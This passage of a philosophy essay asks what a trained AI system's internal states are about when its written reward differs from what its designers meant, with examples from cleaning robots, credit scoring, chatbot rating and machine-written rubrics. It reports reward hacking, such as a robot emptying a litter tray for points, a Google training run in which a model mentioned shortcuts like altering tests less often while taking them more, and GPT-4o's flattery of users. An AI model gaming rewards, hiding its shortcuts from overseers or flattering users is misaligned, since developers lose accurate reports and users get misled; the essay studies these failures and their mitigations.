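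No one seems to have replied directly to the conference paper, but Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument suggests two replies. The first is that a state can depend on other people's beliefs without being about them. A girl who learns chemistry from a teacher, with only the teacher's marks to go by, normally ends up with beliefs about chemistry. But perhaps that is because she wants to know about chemistry. A pupil who only wanted high marks might learn to keep track of what the teacher thinks, and a model trained entirely on ratings is more like that pupil.

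The other reply is that developers tell the raters to prefer accurate answers, so accuracy is explicitly part of what the training selects for. But the instruction can affect the model only by changing the rankings. If it makes raters look up the capital of Australia, they will choose "Canberra", and the training will follow the facts more closely. If the raters feel sure and don't look it up, the rankings stay the same. Someone who still insists that the model's states are about Australia, because the developers meant the rankings to measure accuracy, is using the developers' intention, not just selection, to choose between two contents, as the designer account does.

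The objection also applies to only some kinds of training. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that much of the training after the first stage uses tasks with a correct result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that passes a test. Developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. An answer key can still contain a mistake. But when a test runs a program to check whether it sorts a list, the result depends on what the program does, not on anyone's opinion of it, although someone had to choose the test. The cleaning robot's reward is more like that test, since the sensor weighs what arrives in the pipe.

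If the objection succeeds, it may matter less than it seems. The conference paper also argues that competence in dealing with the world, or at least understanding, doesn't require states directed at the world.

### What reward leaves open

Even without raters, a reward may not determine exactly what a state is about. In the laboratories' training rooms, dust on the floor, larvae in the dust and weight at the sensor occurred together, so X was correlated with each.

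We can rule out the larvae by asking what would have happened without them. If the rooms had been just as dusty but had no beetles, the robot would have received the same rewards and X would have developed in the same way. Larvae without dust would hardly have affected the sensor. The correlation with larvae therefore does not explain the learning, and Dretske's third condition excludes them. The pest-control company would be wrong to think that X was about beetles.

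The robot learned to drive to the patches because weight arrived at the sensor in the pipe, and weight arrived because there was dust on the floor. Both the dust and the weight explain the learning, so the same question does not distinguish between them. For this sort of reason, the philosopher Stephen Stich doubted that Dretske's theory could give beliefs contents as definite as the theory needs. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails.

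One alternative is to look at how a creature uses a signal rather than at what produces it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, illustrates this with monkeys that give different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive. If we treat the robot's steering as the user of X, then X is true when driving to the patch would be appropriate. But the robot isn't trying to survive, so we have to say what the driving is supposed to be appropriate for, which could be more reward or a cleaner floor.

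Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers have worried too much about this. They treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain how systems behave. In their blog post, they also allow that a model's states may have contents that match no human concept. For many purposes, it is enough to know that X responds to dust and causes driving. But a belief has to be true or false on a particular occasion, and sometimes it would be true under one candidate content and false under another.

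Suppose all the dust in the training rooms was dry, and the robot now encounters damp dust that sticks to the carpet. X becomes active, and the robot drives 10 metres but picks nothing up. If X's content is that there is dirt there, X is true and the suction failed. If its content is that dirt will pass the sensor, X is false. Training can't have favoured either content, because both were true of the same patches in training.

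The engineers' intention could settle it. They might have thought of finding dirt and lifting it as separate jobs, and meant the driving only to find dirt. But if another laboratory had thought of them as a single job, X would again be true in one robot and false in its twin, though now only on damp carpets. The difference would have no effect on what either robot did. If the engineers cared about it, they could put damp patches in the training rooms. Each wasted trip would earn a reward of −1, and the robot would learn to leave such patches alone if its camera could tell damp dust from dry. Their intention would then make a difference, but only through the reward.

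A defender of the designer account can still combine the two views by saying that training rules out most contents and the engineers' intentions determine which of the rest is the right one. This gives up less than the written-reward version, since what people meant still helps fix the content. The engineers' intentions could then settle whether X was true of the damp dust, though the pest-control company's could not make X about larvae.

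## What does a state represent when the written reward misses what the engineers meant?

The cleaning robot is working in a cat owner's flat. Five metres away is a litter tray holding 40 grams of clean litter. X, the state that sends the robot to dusty patches, becomes active, and the robot drives over and empties the tray. All 40 grams pass the sensor, so the reward code gives 40 − 0.5 = 39.5 for the trip, about ten times what it gives for a good patch of dust. The engineers wanted the robot to pick up dirt, but the code has rewarded it for emptying a tray of clean litter.

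Here, X's truth depends on whether a successful trip is one that earns the written reward or one that does what the engineers meant. In the training rooms, this made no difference. A 5-metre drive takes 0.5 off the reward, so on the written-reward version of the designer account, X's content is that more than 0.5 grams will pass the sensor, which is true. On the intended-reward version, its content is that there is more than 0.5 grams of dirt there, which is false because the litter is clean.

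### How a reward can miss

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* measures the gap between the two rewards by subtracting the proxy reward from the outcome's true worth to the developers. If the engineers count each gram of clean litter removed as a loss of 1, the trip is worth −40 − 0.5 = −40.5 to them, and the gap is −40.5 − 39.5 = −80. The survey calls a reward misspecified only if it fails to preserve the developers' order of preference, so a gap alone is not enough. If the code rewarded everything at double its worth to the engineers, nearly every trip would have a gap, but the same behaviour would still earn the most reward. The robot's code is misspecified because it gives a higher reward for emptying the tray than for staying put, while the engineers prefer staying put.

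*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) reports a division of such faults, due to Pan and colleagues, into misweighting, ontological errors and errors of scope. The robot's reward could have any of them:

- **Misweighting.** The engineers think a metre of driving costs 0.2, but the code charges 0.1. A 10-metre trip for 1.5 grams of dust then earns 0.5, although it is worth −0.5 to them. X is true on the written-reward version and false on the intended-reward version.
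- **Ontological error.** The code pays for grams in a pipe, when the engineers care about dirt on a floor. This is what goes wrong at the litter tray.
- **Error of scope.** The code pays only for dirt from the hall, when the engineers want the whole flat clean. In a dusty bedroom, X is now false on the written-reward version and true on the intended-reward version.

A faulty reward need not put every state in dispute. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects collected dust so that it can collect the dust again. If the cleaning robot learned this trick, X would send it to the pile it had just made. The pile really does contain dirt, so X would be true on both versions. The versions would differ only on whatever state made the robot empty its dustbin, since emptying it leads to more reward but gets the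 engineers nothing.

### Which verdict fits the robot?

If the intended reward determines what X represents, the robot mistook litter for dirt, whereas if the written reward does, it correctly found something that would go up the pipe. Both descriptions fit the robot's behaviour equally well if it never encountered litter in training and the engineers have switched off learning, because litter looks enough like dust to activate X and the robot drives to whatever activates X.

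The descriptions lead to different expectations once the robot can learn more. A man who sweeps up clean litter because he takes it for dirt will stop when he gets a better look at it. Suppose the engineers fit a sharper camera and resume training, with the same reward, in flats that have litter trays. The robot may well learn to tell litter from dust, but it will then go to the litter first, because a full tray gives a reward of 39.5 and a patch of dust gives 4. Anyone who thought the robot had simply made a mistake would have expected it to stop sweeping up the litter.

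A defender of the intended-reward version could reply that X is false by the engineers' standard, and that nothing in the robot moves it to meet that standard. But then calling X false does little to help us predict what the robot will do, and we attribute beliefs in large part to predict behaviour.

The written reward does not perfectly predict the robot's behavior either. *Reward Function Design*, an introductory post, distinguishes rewards for behavior the programmer did not want from learned values that differ from the reward. Its example of the latter is a person who refuses an addictive drug for fear of becoming addicted, although taking it would be rewarding. Similarly, the robot might have bumped into so many low plastic edges in training that it avoids anything like a tray, even though the code would still give it a reward of 39.5 for emptying one. So the written reward predicts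 behavior best while the robot is learning, or in places much like those where it learned.

The engineers' intentions are a better guide to what the engineers will do. When they hear about the tray, they will call it a fault and change the code. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a way to automate the repair. The method keeps the original reward and adds corrections to particular steps, learned from people's preferences between courses of behaviour. A few corrections may be enough. For example, a correction of −80 for emptying the tray would lower 39.5 to −40.5.

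If the robot then learned to ignore litter and X survived the change, the intended-reward version would imply that X had been about dirt all along and that the repair had made it more reliable. On the written-reward version, X used to be about whatever would go up the pipe and is now about something narrower. The first description sounds more like a repair, but the engineers repaired the reward, and they could have done so without supposing that X had ever been false.

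### Loan records with the wrong labels

Labels can be wrong in much the same way as rewards. SmartCredit, Cappelen and Dever's imaginary credit-scoring network, learned from past cases, each labelled with a score from a human credit assessor.

Suppose the assessor meant to give low scores to people who were unlikely to repay, but misread one box on the form and also gave low scores to reliable borrowers who had just moved house. The trained network now gives a low score to Lucie, the rejected applicant in the book, who always pays her bills and moved last month. We could decide what the low score means by either of two rules:

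- It stands for the property that the low-scored cases in the training data share. This is something like being unlikely to repay or having just moved, so the network is right about Lucie.
- It stands for the property that the assessor meant to pick out, which is being unlikely to repay, so the network is wrong about her.

Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about high risk because of their causal history. This history includes both the assessor's scores and what she meant by them, so it doesn't determine which rule is correct.

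A familiar weakness of the rule about shared properties is that it does not tell us which shared property matters. The low-scored cases have many things in common, including the fact that this assessor gave them low scores. The rule also works badly when there are random slips. If the assessor's pen slipped on 1 case in 1,000, only the slip would connect those cases with the rest, and the network would probably learn to ignore them. It would be perverse to say that the network's low scores meant "unlikely to repay, or scored low by mistake".

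When the error is systematic, the rule about the assessor's meaning fits the network badly. To predict who will get a low score next year, Lucie's bank needs to know about the box on the form.

Still, the case that intentions fix meaning is stronger for the assessor than for the robot's engineers. She used the low score as a sign for high risk, and the network learned to produce the same sign. Its output may therefore take on her meaning, much as a photocopy takes on the meaning of the original. The engineers never used X as a sign for anything, and the assessor likewise never gave a meaning to the units in the middle of SmartCredit.

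### Fewer mentions of shortcuts, but not fewer shortcuts

In a training run at Google, the reward probably missed what the engineers wanted. The training put direct pressure on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and the model came to write less about taking shortcuts without taking fewer of them. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes it.

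Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms to do with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

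Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning, so that the reward no longer depended on it. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. The engineers presumably wanted fewer shortcuts in both runs, so the difference in mentions, on Google's evidence, came from the pressure on the reasoning.

### Treating the code as evidence

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environment she wrote it for, rather than take it literally. They called the task of inferring the intended reward from the written one *inverse reward design*.

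They assume that a designer is likely to write a code to the extent that it leads to behaviour she wants in the training environment. In symbols,

P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

where w̃ is the set of weights in the code (for the robot, +1 per gram and −0.1 per metre), w\* is the set of weights the designer has in mind, and M is the training environment. φ(ξ) lists the relevant features of a trip ξ, such as grams and metres, so w\* · φ(ξ) is what the trip is worth to her. E is the average over the trips that a robot following the code w̃ would make in M. The number β reflects how good she is at writing rewards. With β at 0, she picks a code at random, and with a very high β she almost always picks the best one.

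Bayes' rule then turns this round, to give the probability of each intended reward in the light of the code:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) × P(w\*)

In a small example, the training room contains only one patch, with 5 grams of dust, 10 metres away. The engineers could have written the actual code, which sends the robot to the patch, or a code that only penalizes driving, which keeps it at home. The robot assigns equal prior probability to three things the engineers might have meant, and β is 1. If a trip is worth 4 to the engineers and staying at home is worth 0, the probability that they would write the actual code is e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰), or about 0.98.

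| What the engineers might have meant | Worth of the training trip | Probability of writing this code | Probability in the light of the code | Worth of emptying the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect anything that reaches the sensor | 4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 39.5 |
| Collect dirt but leave litter alone | 4 | 0.98 | 0.44 | −40.5 |
| Don't drive about, since dirt doesn't matter | −1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | −0.5 |

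The code is evidence against the idea that the engineers wanted the robot to stay still. It is not evidence for one of the other two possibilities over the other, because the training room had no litter and the same behaviour would have served either purpose. A cautious robot that judges each action by the worst of the remaining possibilities will compare −40.5 with 0 and leave the tray alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of grass and dirt paths. Lava, which the designer had forgotten about, covered 5 per cent of the test maps but appeared nowhere in training. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava. Those that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it, even without a lava detector. They did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had already sorted each square into a familiar type of terrain. Because such robots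 are cautious about anything unfamiliar, they will also avoid a pot of gold if they haven't seen one before.

Later work loosens some of the assumptions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the intended reward differ in form from the simple one in the code, as long as the robot can estimate how probable each candidate reward is. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains a policy against a set of plausible rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one. The method of correcting particular steps has a similar aim but gets its extra evidence from people's preferences.

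All this research assumes that the engineers meant something and that the code can miss it. This seems to support the intended-reward version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare reading a reward to understanding speech. If a woman says that some of the apples are red, we usually take her to mean that not all are, though her words don't strictly imply it.

But a robot that estimates what its engineers want has states *about* their intentions, which is different from having states whose content those intentions fix. A waiter has beliefs about what his customers want, but their wants don't give his beliefs their content. The robot's estimate can also be wrong. If another team had written the same code but would have been happy to get the litter, their robot would still have reached 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. As with the two laboratories, a difference in intention doesn't affect the robot if it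 leaves no trace in the code or the training.

It could make a difference if the robot could ask its designers what they meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important. Two teams that wanted different things would give different answers about the litter, and their robots would then behave differently. But the answers would have changed what goes on inside the robots.

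### Beliefs inside a reward

A reward can also miss what the engineers want because it contains their beliefs. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them because she believes they are good for her. In that case, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that instead treats vegetables as rewarding in themselves has recorded her belief about health as a liking for vegetables.

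They use a three-state example to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits in the first state, where its reward is 0. It then reaches a stepping stone, where its reward is −1, and can either stay there or move on to a goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to waiting. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average, so a full round takes about 100. An agent that keeps going round averages a reward of (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 per step, which is the best it can do.

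If the engineers write a reward of +1 for the stepping stone instead of −1, because they know it leads to the goal, going round yields (20 + 1)/100 = 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone yields 1. The agent stays there forever and, by the true reward, loses 1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of mixing ends with means, however slight, has the same effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

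Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a ladder to get a key. Researchers trained an agent on a reward learned from people, and this reward was high near the top of the ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

The usual way of learning a reward from people makes such mixing likely. People choose between two short pieces of behaviour, and the learning method assumes that they are comparing the reward in each piece. In fact they often consider where each piece is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this way, the method can learn a reward that consists entirely of expected future reward, give or take a constant. Their proof assumes that the people's expectations are correct, so a reward can be badly wrong even though every belief in it is true. (If many people supply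 the choices, there is also the question of whose beliefs and desires they express.)

A mismatch between the written reward and what the engineers meant is a problem for any attempt to treat the reward as a stand-in for a desire. Suppose the engineers believe that bedrooms are dusty, so they add a point for every moment the robot spends in a bedroom doorway. The robot develops a state, Y, that becomes active when the camera shows a bedroom door and makes the robot drive to the doorway and stay there. If we treat the written reward as the desire, Y's content is roughly that there is a bedroom doorway there. That content is true, and it explains why the robot doesn't move.

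On the intended-reward version, what Y represents depends on what counts as the intention. The engineers meant the code to reward standing in doorways. If that counts as the intention, the two versions agree. But the engineers wanted the robot in the doorway only as a step towards collecting dirt. If collecting dirt is the standard, driving to the doorway succeeds only if there is dirt in the bedroom and the robot goes on to collect it. We could assign the part about dusty bedrooms to the engineers' own belief, using the method that kept sales out of the content of X. Y would then be about the doorway again, but only because we knew which part of the reward expressed a belief and which a desire. The code contains only a number for each doorway, and it would be the same if the engineers just liked seeing robots in doorways.

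So the intended reward is more than a corrected copy of the written one. To work it out, we need to know what the engineers believed as well as what they wanted.

### What makes a reward mistaken?

The case for the intended-reward version can also start from the fact that the code is faulty:

1. The reward code is mistaken in paying for clean litter.
2. Only the engineers' intentions make it mistaken.
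3. So the engineers' intentions set a standard that applies to the robot.
4. Therefore X, which sends the robot to the litter, is false.

The second premise looks right for this robot. The sensor weighed the litter correctly, the code multiplied and subtracted as written, and the learning algorithm worked correctly. If the engineers had only wanted litter collected, nothing would have been wrong.

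Reward signals in animals may be different. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that these signals give a mind evidence about a further quantity it tries to estimate, which he calls basic value. He compares this with sight. We use the signal from the retina to judge how far away a tree is, but our judgement is about the tree's distance, not the retina. So a reward signal can be misleading even if nobody designed it. If a creature's mind aims at healthy eating but its reward signal responds to sugar, the signal will mislead it.

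If de Font-Reaulx is right, a reward can be mistaken by the creature's own standard. But he contrasts this with standard reinforcement learning, in which the same number is both the agent's training signal and its target. The cleaning robot estimates only future reward. A robot that used inverse reward design would instead estimate what the engineers wanted, so their intentions would again be what made the reward mistaken.

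The argument is weakest where it moves from a mistaken reward to a false belief. Suppose a man writes "baking soda" on a shopping list when he means baking powder. His daughter finds a packet of baking soda, believes that it is baking soda, and buys it. The list was mistaken because of what he meant, but her belief was true. Likewise, the robot's code may be mistaken because of what the engineers meant, while X correctly represents that there is plenty there for the pipe.

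A defender of the intended-reward version will point out that the daughter already has beliefs with their own content, whereas X has to get its content from somewhere. That is fair. The shopping list shows only that we can call the reward mistaken without calling X false, and it doesn't prove that the written reward gives X its content. We also don't need the engineers' intentions to explain how the robot can be wrong, since X is false of a clean speckled tile on the written-reward version too.

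The written-reward version has its own difficulty, because it is hard to say what the code in fact rewards. If the sensor sticks and registers 5 grams on every trip, a 10-metre drive to a bare patch of floor gets a reward of 4. If success only meant getting a positive number, X would be true of that patch and of every other patch less than 50 metres away. We could avoid this by saying that the sensor is supposed to weigh what passes it, but the obvious reason for saying so is that the engineers put it there to do that. We could appeal instead to the training, when the sensor worked and the readings came from real dust. This leaves out the engineers' intentions, but then X gets its content from the robot's history, as the rival view holds, and the reward code matters only because it shaped that history.

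## Whose intentions count when many people, or other machines, produce the reward?

One team wrote the cleaning robot's reward, and everyone on it wanted clean floors. A chatbot's reward usually has many more authors, who may want different things. On the designer account, a state's content depends on the desire behind the reward, so the account needs a way to choose among desires when they differ.

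### From principles to a score

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal answers. It then writes responses to prompts, and the company scores them with several reward signals, including whether the answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's published principles and liked by users.

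Suppose the prompt asks which planet has the most known moons. The score for an answer could depend on all of these:

- The company's published principles call for truthful answers.
- Staff write instructions that tell raters to prefer accurate answers, and perhaps how to balance accuracy against clarity.
- Raters look at pairs of answers and choose the better one in each.
- A reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, gives every new answer a number.
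- An automatic checker compares the answer with a key.

Saturn has the most known moons. But if someone compiled the answer key in early 2023, when astronomers briefly knew of more moons around Jupiter, the checker will reward "Jupiter".

### Two raters and three answers

Engineers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, examine as if it were a voting rule. In the formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

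P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability that a rater chooses y is 0.5. If y's reward is higher by 1, it is about 0.73. The engineers look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

This method treats disagreement as noise around a standard that all the raters share. But suppose the first rater cares most about accuracy and the second about readability. Of three answers, A is accurate but dense, B is very easy to read but contains a small mistake, and C is fairly easy to read but wrong.

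| Answer | First rater's ranking | Second rater's ranking | Average share of comparisons won | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 0.25 | −0.76 |

The fitted reward ranks the answers B, A, C, which is neither rater's ranking. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the formula always ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is the Borda count, an old voting rule that favours answers most people find acceptable over answers that divide them.

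The result also depends on which answers the raters saw. Without C, they would split evenly between A and B, so A and B would get the same reward. If the chatbot also produced a near-copy of C, B's lead over A would grow from 0.76 to about 1.25, even though neither rater had changed her mind. Near-copies are common because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

A rater can even gain by misreporting her preferences, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If the first rater pretends to prefer C to B, all three answers tie, so A is no longer behind. Her choices would then be poor evidence of what she wants.

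### Correct, or only convincing?

Suppose training produces an internal state, Z, that activates for some answers and makes the chatbot state them without hedging. Z might represent that an answer is correct, or only that it sounds correct. A user asks about the moons, Z activates, and the chatbot says "Jupiter", which is wrong but convincing.

On the designer account, Z's content is the condition under which flatly stating the answer would satisfy the relevant desire. The table shows what follows from some desires that people connected with the reward might have.

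| Whose desire | What they want | What Z represents | Is Z true of "Jupiter"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Truthful answers | The answer is correct | No |
| An engineer | Good results on the company's tests | The answer would do well on the tests | It depends on the tests |
| A hurried rater | Answers that look right at a glance | The answer looks right at a glance | Yes |
| A user who has bet on Jupiter | To hear that she has won | The answer is the one she hopes for | Yes |

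A careful rater, or a user checking her homework, would want what the company wants. So the account must specify both which role counts and which of that person's desires matter.

The relevant desire is the one that led to the writing of the reward, which partly answers the question. This excludes most users. It also makes the raters doubtful candidates, because they supply choices but don't decide what to do with them. The engineer presumably wants good test results because the company uses the tests to find out whether the machine's answers are truthful. The company therefore looks like the best candidate.

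But users' reactions sometimes enter the reward directly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained with an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought the signal would be useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong. But together with other changes, it weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining flattery. The model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company wanted the ratings to help it find bad answers, but a user who pressed thumbs-up may have meant only that she liked the answer.

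If every source counts in proportion to its weight in the reward, the weights do give Z a content, but that content comes from the written reward and not from a blend of people's intentions. Suppose a flat answer earns 0.7 if it is correct and another 0.3 if the user likes it, while a hedged answer always earns 0.5. A flat answer then earns more than a hedged one exactly when it is correct. If an engineer changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, a flat answer earns more exactly when the user likes it. Z would change from representing that the answer is correct to representing that the user likes it, although everybody still wanted the same things.

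Companies also build on one another's models, so even "the company" can be ambiguous. If a second company trains a copy further without changing Z, the designer account implies that Z keeps the content it got from the first company's desires. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, imagines two providers that train copies of one model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist. The two models happen to end up identical, and he asks whether the same output would mean different things. One could reply that a purpose counts only if it had enough influence on the model. Søgaard objects that two models could then differ in one parameter, at the hundredth decimal place, and only one of them would understand anything.

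### Can a company want something?

The company is the best candidate only if there is something that the company wants. The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed a theory of shared intention in 1993. On his theory, two people share an intention to paint a house together if they meet roughly these conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them paint it.
- Each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
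- All this is common knowledge between them.

If two people plan to paint a house together, but one insists on red all over and the other on blue all over, their plans don't fit together, and they have no shared intention to paint it.

A company's staff may come close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company writes its Model Spec, a public document about how it wants its models to behave. Anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens have written parts of it, and people from several departments approve the final version. The company says they often reach real consensus once they have written down the tradeoffs precisely enough.

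People who agree on a principle can still disagree about cases. Suppose two employees both want the machine to answer truthfully. When a nervous patient asks about the risks of an operation, one would reward a gentle, vague answer and the other would reward the plain figures. Their plans for that case conflict, though they agree completely about moons. If shared intention fixes Z's content, then what Z represents is clear for questions about moons but not for the question about the operation.

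The raters are much further from sharing an intention. They may work alone, know nothing about the other raters and want only to be paid. Margaret Gilbert's rival theory doesn't require matching personal intentions, because it bases group intention on a joint commitment to pursue a goal as a body. But a rater who takes the job has more obviously committed herself to following instructions than to making a truthful chatbot.

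This need not be a problem for the designer account. A couple can share an intention to have a house built even if the bricklayer doesn't share it. Likewise, the company can use raters to carry out its plan, as the robot's engineers used a sensor. But raters, unlike the sensor, have beliefs, and training may shape Z to track those beliefs, as in the case of the raters who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia. Bratman's theory explains how a company can want something, but we still need a reason to think that what it wants fixes the content of Z.

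### A published intention

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a revision of the Model Spec that states its intentions for its models very clearly. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

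The model should neither follow instructions only literally nor privately decide what somebody "really" wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that allows the model to consider how a user would react to relevant information and to raise the point with her, but not to treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including those in the Spec itself.

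So the company's intention refers to the intentions of users. Suppose a woman is writing a multiple-choice quiz and asks for a convincing wrong answer to the question about moons. "Jupiter" is then a good response by the company's standard. If Z makes the chatbot give that answer, then on the designer account Z's content is closer to "this is the answer the user is after" than to "this is correct". The company's single desire still gives Z a single content, but whether that content is true depends on who is asking.

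Someone still has to turn a published intention into a reward. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that its main readers are people, not models. Before "be honest" can affect training, somebody has to decide what counts as honesty, who or what will judge it, and how much it should weigh against the other values. Two teams could make these decisions differently and write different rewards from the same sentence.

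In March 2026, OpenAI gave four reasons why its models did not yet fully match the Spec:

- Training may lag behind changes to the text.
- It may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text.
- It can't cover every situation that will arise.
- A model may produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

A state that tracked what sounds correct would be an example of the last problem if convincing answers in training were usually correct. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged a gap again in October and was testing new training methods.

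The date also matters. If Z belongs to a model that finished training in September, the October text may be evidence of what the company had wanted earlier, but it can't have led anyone to write that model's reward. The text may also be too vague. Mowshowitz complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. If he is right, the published intention is vaguest where we most need it to settle what Z represents.

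### Rewards that machines write

Sometimes no person writes the detailed reward. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles and its judgements are used for training. In *Eureka* (2023), a language model wrote reward code for simulated robots. When the task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, the model rewarded forward speed but also added a penalty for using too much energy, to encourage efficient movement. After seeing the result, a person asked for a revision that would make the behaviour look more like running.

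By 2026, a common method was to score answers with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula:

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is the score on one criterion, and each w is that criterion's weight. Another model can write the criteria, give the scores, or do both. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a DeepSeek model writes and revises a rubric for each question, and an OpenAI model judges the answers against it.

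*IterSynth* (2026) trains a search agent with two roles, planner and synthesizer. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude pairs of runs, one successful and one unsuccessful, and asked it what distinguished them. For each role, Claude produced 20 lists of criteria and merged them into one list of at most five items. The researchers then used these lists unchanged throughout the reinforcement learning.

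Suppose one of Claude's criteria had been that a good planner consults at least two sources. The researchers want correct answers and have never thought about the number of sources. Training produces a state, V, that becomes active when the agent has found only one source and makes it search again. The agent looks up a company's address in the official register, which is certainly right, and V makes it look for another source. Under Claude's criterion, the further search succeeds if the agent had only one source, so V is true. But the researchers would count the search as a success only if the answer still needed checking, which makes V false by their standard.

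### Whose desire is at the end of the chain?

If the relevant desire belongs to whoever wrote the reward, V's content depends on what Claude wanted. Claude may want nothing, and then V gets no content from it. Or Claude may have desires whose content comes from the people and programs that produced Claude's own reward. Some of those programs may have been earlier language models with rewards of their own, in which case each step explains one machine's content by assuming another's.

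The chain of machines ends in people, because people set up the first computers less than a century ago. But it branches back to the researchers who trained the search agent, to Anthropic's staff, and to the raters whose choices helped to train Claude. These people may also have wanted nothing more specific than a useful assistant, and we couldn't tell from that whether V is about sources or about answers that need checking.

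A better version of this reply traces the intentions back only as far as the researchers. They adopted Claude's criteria because they wanted a good search agent, without assuming anything about what Claude wanted. Adopting the criteria made them the researchers' own, just as a manager makes a letter her own by signing it, even if her secretary drafted it. The same reasoning suggests that the penalty in the running example served the wish for a fast runner, even though nobody had asked for the penalty. This avoids the regress as long as some person adopts the reward for a purpose. It would not help if an AI system decided on its own to train another system and nobody knew.

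Another reply is that the chain need not end, just as we can explain a hen by the egg it came from without finding the first hen. But content that depends on somebody else's content is more like borrowed money. If everyone in a village has only what they borrowed from a neighbour, adding more neighbours doesn't explain where the money came from. Dennett denies that people are any better placed to end the chain, because he traces human intentionality back to natural selection.

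The comparison with hens works only if each author merely causes the next machine to have its states. Claude's criteria would then have shaped V through training, and V would have its content because of what it does and how it developed. Such a chain can be any length, since nothing in it has to get its content from anything else. But on this view Claude's desires, like the researchers', matter to V only in the way the parents' thoughts about the berries mattered to their daughter's belief.

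## Does the question survive if no intentionality is original?

People who worry that a machine's content is only derived usually assume that someone else's content is original. The engineers want clean floors, but hardly anyone asks what makes their desire about clean floors. Daniel Dennett took up that question in his 1987 essay *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, where he argued that people's intentionality is derived too, because natural selection made us much as we make robots. If he is right, a machine's beliefs aren't inferior to ours just because their content is derived.

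### Coins, frogs and marsh gas

Dennett begins with the drinks machine that is moved from America to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas instead of American quarters. His retelling in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) adds a counter, which reads 1,435,792 when the machine leaves America. Nobody resets it, so the first Panamanian coin moves it to 1,435,793.

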